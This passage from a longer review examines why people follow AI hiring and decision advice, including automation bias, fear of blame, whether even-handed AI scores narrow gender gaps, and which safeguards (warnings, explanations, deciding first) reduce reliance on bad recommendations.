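If all three costs are 1, the limit falls from 50% to 33%. A recruiter who has considered everything, including the recommendation, and sees a 40% chance that the candidate is bad would hire them if blame were not an issue. Fear of blame leads the recruiter to reject the candidate, even though the recruiter's opinion of them hasn't changed.

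The model implies that fear of blame matters most when decisions are uncertain. A recruiter who knows that a candidate is good has no error to fear. When any choice could easily turn out badly, the recruiter is tempted to follow the program to avoid blame. Doing so ignores some of what the recruiter knows, and in some cases the employer would get better decisions with no advice.

Albright used Kentucky's bail reform to test this explanation against the idea that judges treat recommendations only as information. The new recommendation followed directly from risk levels that most judges already used, so information alone should not have changed their decisions, but judges became more lenient. Even for defendants facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a program, the rate of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

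These results fit Albright's view that the recommendation shielded judges from blame. Judges seem less likely to have followed it to save effort, because they could override it with a few words, such as "flight risk". However, they may also have been responding to what the state legislature wanted. They had been lenient in only 32% of cases before, and the new recommendation called for leniency in about 90%. The change in their decisions does not show whether they feared blame or accepted the new policy.

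Fear of blame cannot explain much of the Washington result, since nobody was going to hold the volunteers responsible for a bad hire. At a company, accountability could make recruiters more or less likely to follow the program. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable reduced automation bias. But while having to justify every choice gives recruiters a reason to check the program's recommendations, they have a reason to agree with them if they only have to justify overrides.

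### Lowered responsibility

People may also check a decision less carefully because they feel that the machine made it. Some researchers call this a "moral buffer" between a person and the consequences of a decision. A recruiter who feels that the program made the choice may see little need to examine it. This differs from protection from blame because it can happen even when nobody would ever learn of a mistake.

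If this is right, people should check the same work less carefully when they see the machine as its author. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 813 managers in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Wiles is an economist at Boston University, and the other researchers work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The managers had 20 minutes to find errors in five documents. HR managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex, who reported to them.

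Labelling the documents as the work of an AI employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes across the whole sample. It did make a difference among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their staff or workflow charts, a group that made up 23% of the managers in an earlier survey. Wiles and colleagues scored each manager's review from 0 to 1, based on how many of the errors they found and how many of the problems they marked were real. Managers in this group scored about 0.44 when they thought a tool had produced the documents and 0.07 (16%) lower when they thought an AI employee had.

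They also assigned themselves about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, and gave the AI about 8 points more. Calling the documents' author a human employee did not have these effects. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the idea by saying that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think that Steve had made the mistake.

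The AI employee label also made these managers more likely to request a second review, by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. Requesting one was often the right decision, although Wiles described it to HRD as "kicking it down the road". The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and those in this group who thought a tool had written the documents found only 37% on average. Some managers may have realised that they had missed many of the errors.

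The evidence for lowered responsibility is suggestive but limited. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to this group, only about 60 of them saw each label. Their organisations had chosen to put AI agents on their charts, so they may also have differed from other organisations in ways that affected the results. Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they compared managers by AI use, industry or company size, which makes some of these other explanations less likely. The managers also assigned responsibility after reviewing the documents, so those who knew they had checked less carefully may have blamed the AI for that reason.

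BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, participants found 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. It omits the most important qualification, which is that the effect appeared only in organisations that already had AI agents on their org charts.

Explanations of AI advice may also shift responsibility to the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues gave 200 people AI advice on a price classification task and showed some of them the reasons for it. Explanations that made the AI seem more transparent directly reduced how often people abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. But they also increased people's trust in the AI and led them to hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more of these mistakes. Because the researchers randomly assigned only the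 explanations, they cannot be sure that holding the AI responsible caused the mistakes.

### Comparing the experiments

The experiments with the highest and lowest adherence rates gave people very different tasks.

| | Washington volunteers | Dutch citizens | Italian and German professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Interview three of five applicants | Dismiss one of three teachers | Choose one of two applicants |
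| Closeness of candidates | Four were nearly tied | Written evaluations differed clearly | At most two grades apart |
| Evidence against the advice | Almost none | A written evaluation | Varied from pair to pair |
| Time and reading | Four minutes for five résumés | Three short evaluations | Six facts about each applicant |
| Format of advice | Tick or cross | Score from 1 to 10 | Grade, with reasons |
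| What people were told | It was a new tool | It was 95% accurate | Which type of program it was, with a warning if it used gender and nationality |
| Pay | Flat fee | No right answer to reward | More for a successful choice |
| Choices matching the advice | About 90% | About 11% | About 55% |

The adherence rates are not directly comparable because someone choosing at random would match the advice about half the time in the Washington experiment and in the Italian and German one, but a third of the time in the Dutch one. The Dutch rate was well below a third because most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

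A simple formula shows how much other evidence can matter:

log-odds of following = pull of the advice + other evidence + stereotype

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from any experiment. The advice has a pull of 2.2, and a stereotype that matches it adds 0.4.

| Other evidence | Followed, no stereotype | Followed, stereotype agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None, because candidates are tied (0) | 90% | 93% |
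| Cancels out the advice (−2.2) | 50% | 60% |
| Strongly against the advice (−4.3) | 11% | 15% |

People can follow the same advice 90% or 11% of the time, depending on the other evidence. The stereotype has the same strength in every row, but it adds ten percentage points in the middle row and only three or four in the others. Its effect is therefore hard to detect when nearly everyone follows or rejects the advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, an experiment would need about 400 choices of each kind in the middle row, 870 in the bottom row and 1,300 in the top row. Adherence was near one extreme or the other in both the Washington and Dutch experiments, which may be one reason they provide so little evidence about stereotypes.

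The experiments suggest that the pull of advice varies, although the illustration assumes it is constant. The pull is the log-odds of choosing the recommended option with advice minus the log-odds without it. For high-status jobs in the Washington experiment, severe advice favouring White candidates raised the share of choices for them from 49.3% to 90.4%, a pull of about 2.3. In the French experiment, an algorithm's wrong advice raised the share of recruiters who preferred the weaker candidate from 36% to 55%, a pull of 0.8. The Italian and German professionals chose an applicant who was two grades ahead about 55% of the time, which implies a pull of 0.2 if they would otherwise have been evenly split.

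In the Dutch experiment, the dismissal rate was 11% for the lowest-scoring teacher and 9% for the third teacher, which also suggests a pull of about 0.2. Combined with other evidence worth −2.3, that pull would produce the same 11% as the bottom row of the illustration. So we can't tell from an adherence rate alone whether people resisted persuasive advice or barely noticed it.

### Why the pull of advice differs

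Neither warnings about bias nor a lack of reward explains why the Italian and German professionals gave the advice so little weight. They gave the fair program no more weight than the generic one, even though the fair program came without such a warning. They also lost money by ignoring the grades. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no effect, so payment for accuracy seems to be a weak influence in general.

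The format of the advice is a more promising explanation. A tick is a direct recommendation, while a recruiter has to decide what a score or grade means. Advice had the most influence in the experiments in Washington and France, which both used explicit recommendations. Albright's results also suggest this, because judges changed their decisions when Kentucky added a recommendation to the risk levels they already had. But none of these hiring experiments compared ticks with scores for the same candidates, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

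The Washington volunteers also had the most to read and only four minutes to read it, so they may have relied more on the ticks to save effort. The pathology results suggest that time pressure alone might not have this effect.

### What reviews of many experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 74 studies, summarised in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that the relative abilities of the person and the AI matter more than explanations do. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence accounted for the differences between studies.

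Haag (2026) reached a similar conclusion in another meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People did better with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but the explanations added little beyond the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits.

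Both meta-analyses measured the quality of people's decisions, not how often they followed the advice. An explanation could make people defer more without changing their average performance if the gains from following good advice cancelled out the losses from following bad advice. The results also don't show whether recommendations influence people more than scores do, since explanations and confidence ratings are different features.

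Expertise and personal involvement may matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies that looked for automation bias. Five of those that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. In seven other studies, experts did something close to their normal work. Three of these found much weaker evidence of bias, and four found none. The review suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the advice properly.

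This pattern fits the contrast between the Washington volunteers and the child-welfare workers, but the review covers few studies, and those with different types of participants often used different types of tasks too. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict an outcome, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which is harder than judging something they can check. Hiring also requires prediction, even from experts. The French recruiters were professionals doing a familiar task, and an algorithm's wrong advice still swayed them.

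## Can advice that contradicts a stereotype make hiring fairer?

Advice that ignores or contradicts a stereotype can probably make hiring somewhat fairer, but the evidence for this is thin. AI scores that treated men and women alike seem to have narrowed a gender gap in one field experiment, but in another study people accepted fewer recommendations from a system designed to avoid gender bias. One reason for hope is that the Washington volunteers followed severely biased advice about equally often whether it fitted or contradicted a stereotype. If people follow a program whichever group it favours, an employer could use a better program to correct people's biases.

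### How much bias could a score remove?

Suppose that a recruiter's final rating of a candidate is a weighted average of the rating they would have given alone and the program's score, with a weight of *w* on the score. The gap between men's and women's average ratings is then a weighted average too:

final gap = (1 − *w*) × recruiter's own gap + *w* × program's gap

If the recruiter would rate men five points above equally good women, and *w* is 0.4, a program that scores both groups equally reduces the gap to three points. To remove the gap, the program would have to score women 7.5 points above men. So unless recruiters defer completely, scoring both groups equally reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. Selective adherence would weaken the correction further.

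### AI scores for web developers

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) studied applicants for a real web developer job in the United States. The applicants typed answers to five interview questions, and a commercial AI tool scored them out of 100. The researchers then paid 507 people who worked in tech to rate four applicants each, two men and two women, on how well they would do the job. About 84% of these evaluators had experience with hiring decisions, and all knew their ratings would help decide who went forward.

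Every evaluator read the applicants' answers and a short profile. One group also saw first names, another saw first names and AI scores, and a third saw neither. The AI tool gave women an average score of 32 and men 30, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its advice was therefore even-handed in a male-dominated field and did not clearly favour women.

Evaluators who saw only names rated men 2.9 points above women (*p* = .03). With AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and no longer significant. With names hidden, it was 0.2 points, which suggests that knowing an applicant's gender caused the original gap.

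The tool's scores lowered the average rating from 73 to 56, towards the tool's own average of 31, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.4 on the tool's scores. Only 8% of ratings were within five points of the tool's score, so evaluators were not just copying it. With a weight of 0.4, the averaging formula predicts a final gap of about 0.9 points, close to the 1.1 the researchers found. These results are consistent with evaluators blending the tool's scores with their own opinions in much the same way for men and women.

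Avery and colleagues conclude that the scores closed the gender gap, but their evidence doesn't firmly support this. A significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another do not show that the two gaps differ. In a direct comparison, the difference between the average gaps was not significant (*p* = .22). It was significant only near the top of the ratings, at the 90th percentile, where it was 6.6 points (*p* = .02). Ratings also varied much more when evaluators saw the scores, which made any remaining gap harder to detect.

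The results were more encouraging among evaluators who believed that men were better at web development. Seeing AI scores significantly narrowed the gap in their ratings, from 5.6 points in men's favor to 0.6. Selective adherence predicts the opposite, because these evaluators should have resisted the women's scores most. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and they asked about these beliefs only after the ratings. Some bias may also have remained, since evaluators overall were six percentage points more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his.

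### How applicants responded to AI assessment

An employer's use of AI can also affect who applies. Before the ratings, Avery and colleagues told 726 interested people that either AI or a hiring team would assess their answers. Among women, 52% completed the application when they expected human assessors and about 69% when they expected AI. Among men, the rates were 60% and about 48%. In a survey of tech workers, women expected more bias from people than from AI, which may explain why more women completed the application when they expected AI.

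The researchers combined the effects on applicants and evaluators in a simulation. Using AI at both stages raised women's share of candidates at the 90th percentile of ratings by 7.7 percentage points, or 160%, which implies a rise from about 5% to 12.5%.

A larger experiment did not reproduce the effect on applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, invited about 2,500 applicants for three tech jobs to record interviews, telling some that AI would assess them and others that people would. Completion rates were lower among those told to expect AI, by about one percentage point for women and three for men, but neither the overall effect nor the gender difference was significant. The interview format may explain the different results, since applicants in the earlier study typed their answers, but employers cannot count on AI assessment to attract women.

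### A tool that scored women higher than recruiters did

The 2026 experiment also compared how a commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters scored 1,019 completed interviews. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool analysed only the transcripts and had no direct information about anyone's gender or race. The table shows who would have made a shortlist of the top 10%.

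| Group | Share of all interviewees | Share of recruiters' shortlist | Share of AI tool's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 42% |
| Under-represented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic) | 32% | 30% | 42% |

The recruiters' shortlist had roughly the same make-up as the interviewees, so most of the difference comes from the tool favouring women and minorities. This would be fair if their answers were better. The tool's scores did predict who would have a new job or role about a year later. When the researchers considered both scores together, a one-standard-deviation increase in the tool's score was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance of this, compared with 0.9 points for the recruiters' score.

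The difference between those two figures was only borderline significant, and the scores together explained 2% of the variation in who changed jobs. Finding a new job is also a crude measure of ability, because it depends on other employers' decisions and biases. The scores predicted success about equally well for men and women, but this does not show that men and women with the same score were equally good.

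The recruiters never saw the AI scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the tool's advice. On average, the recruiters scored men 0.11 standard deviations above women, and the tool scored women 0.25 above men. If the recruiters had given the tool a weight of 0.4, the two gaps would almost have cancelled out, but nobody has tested that prediction.

### Manual, AI-driven and combined search in Denmark

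Having people work with a program might make hiring fairer even if the program is biased. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes 58,765 vacancies handled between April 2023 and July 2025 by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a program recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the list before searching the database themselves, or skip the list. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy. The search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

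The researchers measured gender balance with a ratio:

ratio = share of available women contacted ÷ share of available men contacted

A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter. To calculate the ratio for the program alone, the researchers assumed that it automatically contacted its top-ranked candidates, and that it contacted the same number of candidates as the recruiter actually contacted.

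| Method | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, contacts from the list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, contacts from later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters contacted a higher proportion of women from the list than they would have by following the program's own ranking, and an even higher proportion in their later searches. The researchers suggest that seeing the recommendations improved those searches. Alternatively, the list may have already supplied many of the obvious male candidates, so the recruiters who kept searching found more women.

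The paper also overstates the advantage of combined search over manual search. It reports a difference of 0.063, but its averages differ by only 0.041. The 0.063 figure matches the difference in the later searches alone.

Even that smaller difference may come from the vacancies, since recruiters often decided whether to check the list based on a job's difficulty or industry. This can be tested because the program produced a list for every vacancy, whether or not recruiters checked it. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, and the paper's figures imply about 0.68 for those where they didn't. Recruiters didn't influence either figure, so the checked vacancies probably suited more of the women in the database. This accounts for a difference of about 0.03, which is most of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI.

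The comparison between recruiters and the program is more reliable. Where recruiters checked the list, their selections had a better ratio than the program's top candidates for the same vacancies (0.85 against 0.71). But Jobindex does not know who was hired, and the ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, including many unsuitable for the job.

### When the effect depends on the model

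People can also absorb more bias from some programs than from others. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four people who worked in a particular occupation, such as surgeon. The other four worked in a similar occupation, such as physician. Each group had equal numbers of men and women, so an unbiased worker would identify men's and women's occupations correctly at the same rate.

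Some workers chose alone, while others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler "bag of words" model that relies on which words appear in a biography, or a program that picked at random. The table shows the percentage of women correctly identified minus the percentage of men, so a positive number means a bias towards women. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

| Occupation | No advice | Neural network | Bag of words | Random |
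|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9* | +3 | +15* | +7 |
| Teacher | +10* | +2 | +7 | +3 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −3 | −16* | −13* |

The workers showed no significant bias in the other three occupations, with or without advice. The bag-of-words model, used alone, favoured women as paralegals by 23 points and men as surgeons by 16, and workers who used it were biased in the same directions. Workers accepted 70% to 81% of its wrong recommendations, depending on the occupation, and 50% to 66% of the neural network's, even though both models' advice looked the same on screen. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand.

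Workers were also more accurate with the bag-of-words model than with the neural network in all six occupations. An employer who chose between the two by accuracy alone would have picked the bag-of-words model, which left people more biased.

It is less certain that the neural network corrected people's bias. The paper's text describes the network as unbiased, but the figures show significant gaps of 7 to 11 points in three occupations. Random advice could dilute a bias but should not create one, yet workers who saw the random program's advice had a gap of 13 points for surgeons, compared with six for those who chose alone. If a seven-point change can arise by chance, so could the neural network's apparent corrections of six points for paralegals and eight for teachers.

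### When people reject less stereotyped advice

People may also be less willing to accept advice that doesn't fit a stereotype. For *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built two systems that recommended college majors based on the books, films and other things a student liked. One drew on the choices of people of the same gender, and recommended computer science only to men. The other used a method for removing gender differences.

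The second system represented each student's interests as a vector, *p*. The researchers found the direction, *v*, that separated the average woman from the average man, and subtracted each student's position along it:

*p*′ = *p* − (*p* · *v*)*v*

This system recommended computer science to men and women at similar rates. The researchers asked 202 students whether they would consider the majors recommended to them, counting "yes" as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.28 for the debiased system and 0.37 for the stereotyped one (*p* < .01). Across both systems, students were least willing to consider majors they thought were dominated by the opposite sex.

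Gender may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had also adjusted the debiased system to stop it favouring popular majors, so it may have suggested more obscure ones. About four in five students had already settled on a major, which left them little reason to accept any suggestion. The students were also judging advice about their own lives, and one who avoids a male-dominated major might still accept a program's advice to interview a woman for a job in that field.

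### What if the advice changes?

A recruiter who follows fair advice without judging it will probably follow biased advice too. An employer's fair program could be replaced by a biased one through an update or a change of supplier. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a study of five leading language models. Given such biases, an employer can't safely assume that a new model will treat each group as the old one did.

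Supporters of AI advice can reply that recruiters are biased too, so the choice is between two imperfect systems. In the averaging model, a program reduces the gap against women as long as its own gap is smaller than the recruiters'. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci estimate that using their tool would leave fewer women among the top applicants than using no AI only if the tool were substantially biased against women.

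However, their estimate assumes that applicants respond to AI as they did in the 2024 experiments, and the 2026 experiment found no such response. It also assumes that evaluators would give a biased score as much weight as an unbiased one. For the ratings alone, the averaging model implies that a much smaller bias would widen the gap, starting when the tool scored women about three points below men. Many employers may also use the same program, so its bias could affect far more applicants than one recruiter's would.

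### Could favouring a group be unlawful?

Even-handed advice reduces bias but doesn't remove it. An employer could go further and raise women's scores until the final ratings are equal, but this may be illegal. Peng and colleagues warn that anti-discrimination law forbids a model from using characteristics such as gender in its predictions, even to reduce bias. That is a broad summary, and the rules vary between countries, but a man who lost an interview because of such an adjustment could plausibly claim discrimination.

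A program can also favour one group without knowing anyone's gender. An employer that interviewed the top 10% of applicants according to the 2026 tool would have selected men at about half the rate of women. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites a rule of thumb from American regulators that treats a ratio of selection rates below 80% as a cause for concern. Choosing more women would not be favouritism if they gave better answers. The scores can show this only to the extent that they measure what the job requires, and the evidence on their accuracy is limited.

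An employer may be able to avoid the problem by removing the source of the bias instead of adding an opposite bias. In the web developer experiment, hiding names left almost no gender gap. But Jobindex's recruiters contacted women less often even with names hidden, and names cannot stay hidden at an interview.

### Does autonomy matter apart from the outcome?

If a program produced fair shortlists because recruiters accepted its recommendations without thinking, some people would still object that the recruiters were no longer making their own decisions. Wilson and Caliskan describe the influence of biased AI on hiring as a threat to individual autonomy. If autonomy means acting for reasons you recognise as your own, even good advice can undermine it, especially if you do not notice its influence.

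This objection is most persuasive when the advice concerns a person's own life. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers may need to "nudge" people into accepting debiased career recommendations, but they acknowledge that a student may avoid a field because they expect discrimination there. Nudging a woman into such a field might improve its gender balance while exposing her to discrimination, and she is entitled to decide whether to take that risk.

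A recruiter has a weaker claim to autonomy, because they use their employer's authority to make decisions about other people. The employer may limit that authority, for example by hiding names, and a recruiter has no right to act on prejudice. Choosing without AI also doesn't guarantee autonomy. The evaluators in the web developer experiment rated women lower when they could see names, and many of them would presumably have rejected that influence if they had noticed it.

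Recruiters' independence still matters to applicants. A rejected applicant has an interest in a decision that someone can explain and reconsider, and a recruiter who only passed on a program's choice can do neither. A program that points out relevant experience the recruiter missed can make the decision fairer, and the recruiter can still defend it. If the recruiter instead accepts a green tick because they are short of time, the same person might reach the shortlist, but the recruiter won't be able to explain why.

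## Which safeguards make people less likely to follow bad advice?

Researchers have not yet found a safeguard that reliably makes people reject bad hiring advice while still accepting good advice. Asking recruiters to judge candidates before they see the recommendation has the best support, though most of the evidence comes from outside hiring. Explaining the AI's recommendations has repeatedly failed to help people spot mistakes, and a warning made people check more but did not improve their choices.

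A safeguard can reduce reliance on bad advice and still make decisions worse if it also leads people to reject good advice. Suppose a program is right about 80 of 100 candidates, and a recruiter accepts 90% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. The recruiter catches two of the 20 mistakes and wrongly overrides eight good recommendations. If a warning makes the recruiter accept only 80%, they catch four mistakes but override 16 good recommendations. A safeguard improves decisions only if people catch more additional mistakes than the additional good recommendations they override.

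### Taking an implicit association test first

Some of the Washington volunteers took the implicit association test before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how strongly people link race with status. In about five minutes of timed sorting, volunteers sorted faces or surnames by race and words such as "capable" and "unskilled" by status.

Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first can raise the selection of stereotype-contradicting candidates by 13%. This figure comes from high-status jobs, where the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0 percentage points and the preference for Hispanic candidates by 12.7. For Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6-point fall in preference in low-status jobs. This counts as less stereotyped because the stereotype links Asian people with low-status work, but an Asian applicant for a housekeeping job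 would have been worse off.

The statistical support is weak. The effect of task order differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs (*p* = .006), but no direct comparison between people who took the test first and people who screened first was significant. Volunteers' test scores did not predict their choices either.

A further problem, visible in the paper's full statistical output, is that the *p* = .006 result applies only to the scenario without advice, which the model uses as its reference condition. The output implies that, in that scenario, volunteers who screened first favoured White candidates about 56% of the time for high-status jobs and 35% for low-status ones. Among those who took the test first, the figures were about 42% and 48%. Across the five kinds of advice, the estimated effect was on average only about a quarter as large.

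The effect did not differ significantly between the scenarios with and without advice (*p* = .62), so the test may have worked equally well in both. A broader check of whether task order changed people's response to advice narrowly missed significance (*p* = .058). The experiment therefore doesn't rule out some benefit for people who receive AI advice, but its clearest result is for people working without AI.

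People can also make less stereotyped choices without becoming more resistant to advice. If they start choosing more Black candidates for a management job, they are following a program less if it favours White candidates, but more if it favours Black candidates. At best, the test would reduce automation bias when the advice fits stereotypes and increase it when the advice contradicts them.

### Explaining the advice and allowing more time

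An explanation could help a recruiter notice that a program has misread a résumé. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with the explanation methods of the time in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and HR employees judged whether applicants were suitable to head quality management at a car company. Each person compared 16 two-page résumés with a list of criteria, so every decision had a right answer. Some saw advice, which was right 75% of the time.

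The first two experiments compared advice from an AI with advice from a colleague. In the other three, all the advice came from an AI, and some people who received it also saw an explanation. This was either a heatmap, which coloured the words that most influenced the program, or a set of bars showing how fully the applicant met each criterion, with green for those fully met and red for the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, combining people who did and did not see explanations.

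| Participants and task | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per résumé | 68.2 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| HR employees, 45 seconds | 68.2 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| Students, 60 seconds, heatmap test | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| Students, no time limit, heatmap test | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| Students, bar chart test | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points in every experiment, and explanations did not prevent this. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a correct decision with a heatmap were 1.26 times the odds without one in the first test and 0.75 times in the second. With bar charts, the odds were 1.07 times as high as without them. None of these differences was statistically significant. Explanations did not significantly change how much people gained from right advice either. However, bar charts made people more confident in their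 decisions when the advice was wrong.

More time did not help noticeably. Wrong advice lowered students' scores by 9.5 points when they had a minute per résumé and by 10.6 points when they had no time limit. These were separate experiments, and only 95 people received advice in the untimed one, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, the results give employers little reason to expect that a longer deadline alone will solve the problem.

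Explanations can change which recommendations people reject without improving their judgement. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) describes an experiment in which people decided whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes. The explanations highlighted gendered words for one model and words relevant to the job for the other.

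In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the advice than people who saw job-related words, but their overrides were no more accurate. They overrode more of the stereotyped recommendations, for example by identifying more women as professors, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. They made different mistakes but no fewer of them, which narrowed the gap between men's and women's error rates.

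Highlighting job-related words widened the gap instead. This is a serious problem for employers because a program can discriminate without using any obviously gendered words, and an explanation that lists only skills and experience may reassure a recruiter who should be suspicious.

Explanations may work better when they make the AI's advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A recruiter can quickly check a statement such as "no nursing licence" if it links to the relevant part of the résumé, but a general account of why someone is a "strong match" offers little to check. Fluent explanations can also create false confidence. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models,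 cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of the models' answers.

### Warning people about errors and bias

A warning is easy to add and can change how people work. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave 93 people, mostly students, a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs. Participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

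One group read a warning that similar systems sometimes made errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15.2 of the most detailed profile pages, compared with 8.3 in the group without the warning. In the second task, they spent longer reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot. They also thought they had made better decisions.

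The warned group did not make measurably better decisions. Out of five suitable applicants, they found an average of 4.39 in each task, while the unwarned group found 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Neither difference was significant. Most people did well without a warning, which left little room for improvement, and groups of about 30 were too small to detect a modest gain. People who checked more tended to choose better, whichever instructions they had read, but this may be because conscientious or able participants did both.

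A more specific warning can show how biased the program is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole using profiles based on real criminal records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers generated the recommendations and charts themselves. Half the recommendations were right, and half the charts showed high bias.

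Agreement with the AI was 58.9% without the charts and 56.6% with them, which was not a significant reduction (*p* = .31), and accuracy stayed at about 60%. The comparison combined recommendations with high-bias and low-bias charts, so it cannot show whether people rejected recommendations with high-bias charts more often. The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

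Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. They calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. The average gap was 26.6 points for people working alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the AI and charts. But participants made only 8 decisions alone, compared with 16 with the AI and 32 with the AI and charts, and gaps based on fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance.

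If someone is equally accurate for both groups, with a probability *p* of being right, and makes *n* decisions about each, the average gap from luck alone is roughly:

0.8 × √[2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

At 60% accuracy, chance alone would produce an average gap between groups of about 28 points with four decisions per group, 20 with eight and 14 with sixteen. The results follow this pattern, so chance can explain the whole apparent improvement, although Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the experiment found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions.

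The professionals in Italy and Germany also followed biased programs as often as fair ones, despite a warning. Wilson and colleagues suggest teaching people to notice biased advice, citing *Michael is better than Mehmet*. But in that experiment, people who noticed the bias corrected the scores no more than those who missed it. A recruiter who knows a program is biased still has to work out which recommendations to change, and by how much.

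### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hiring software can hide its recommendation until the recruiter has entered a provisional choice, then show the recommendation and let them revise that choice. A recruiter who has already judged the candidates is less likely to use the recommendation as a substitute for reading their résumés. Researchers call this kind of safeguard a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts automatic acceptance.

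*AI Watchdog* cites earlier research in which forcing methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, in tasks where people made one decision at a time. But the same paper cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The methods did worst among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* notes that forcing methods can even increase automation bias.

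People who decide first can still abandon a good judgement, as some of the pathology experts did when they saw the AI's advice. They may also defend their first choice against good advice. Logg and colleagues' participants, who guessed before seeing the algorithm's estimate, gave that estimate too little weight. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so neither shows how much deciding first helped or hurt.

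In hiring, the evidence is more about how recruiters feel than how accurate they are. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who studied the candidates before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and felt more capable than people who saw the ranking first.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation has an advantage over the other safeguards when candidates are nearly tied, as in the Washington experiment. Careful checking will not reveal a mistake in such cases, because every recommended candidate is suitable, but a recruiter who has already chosen needs the recommendation less. The recruiter's own preferences would then have more influence, so deciding first would protect applicants from a biased program but not from a biased recruiter. Nobody has yet tested it on tied candidates with biased hiring advice.

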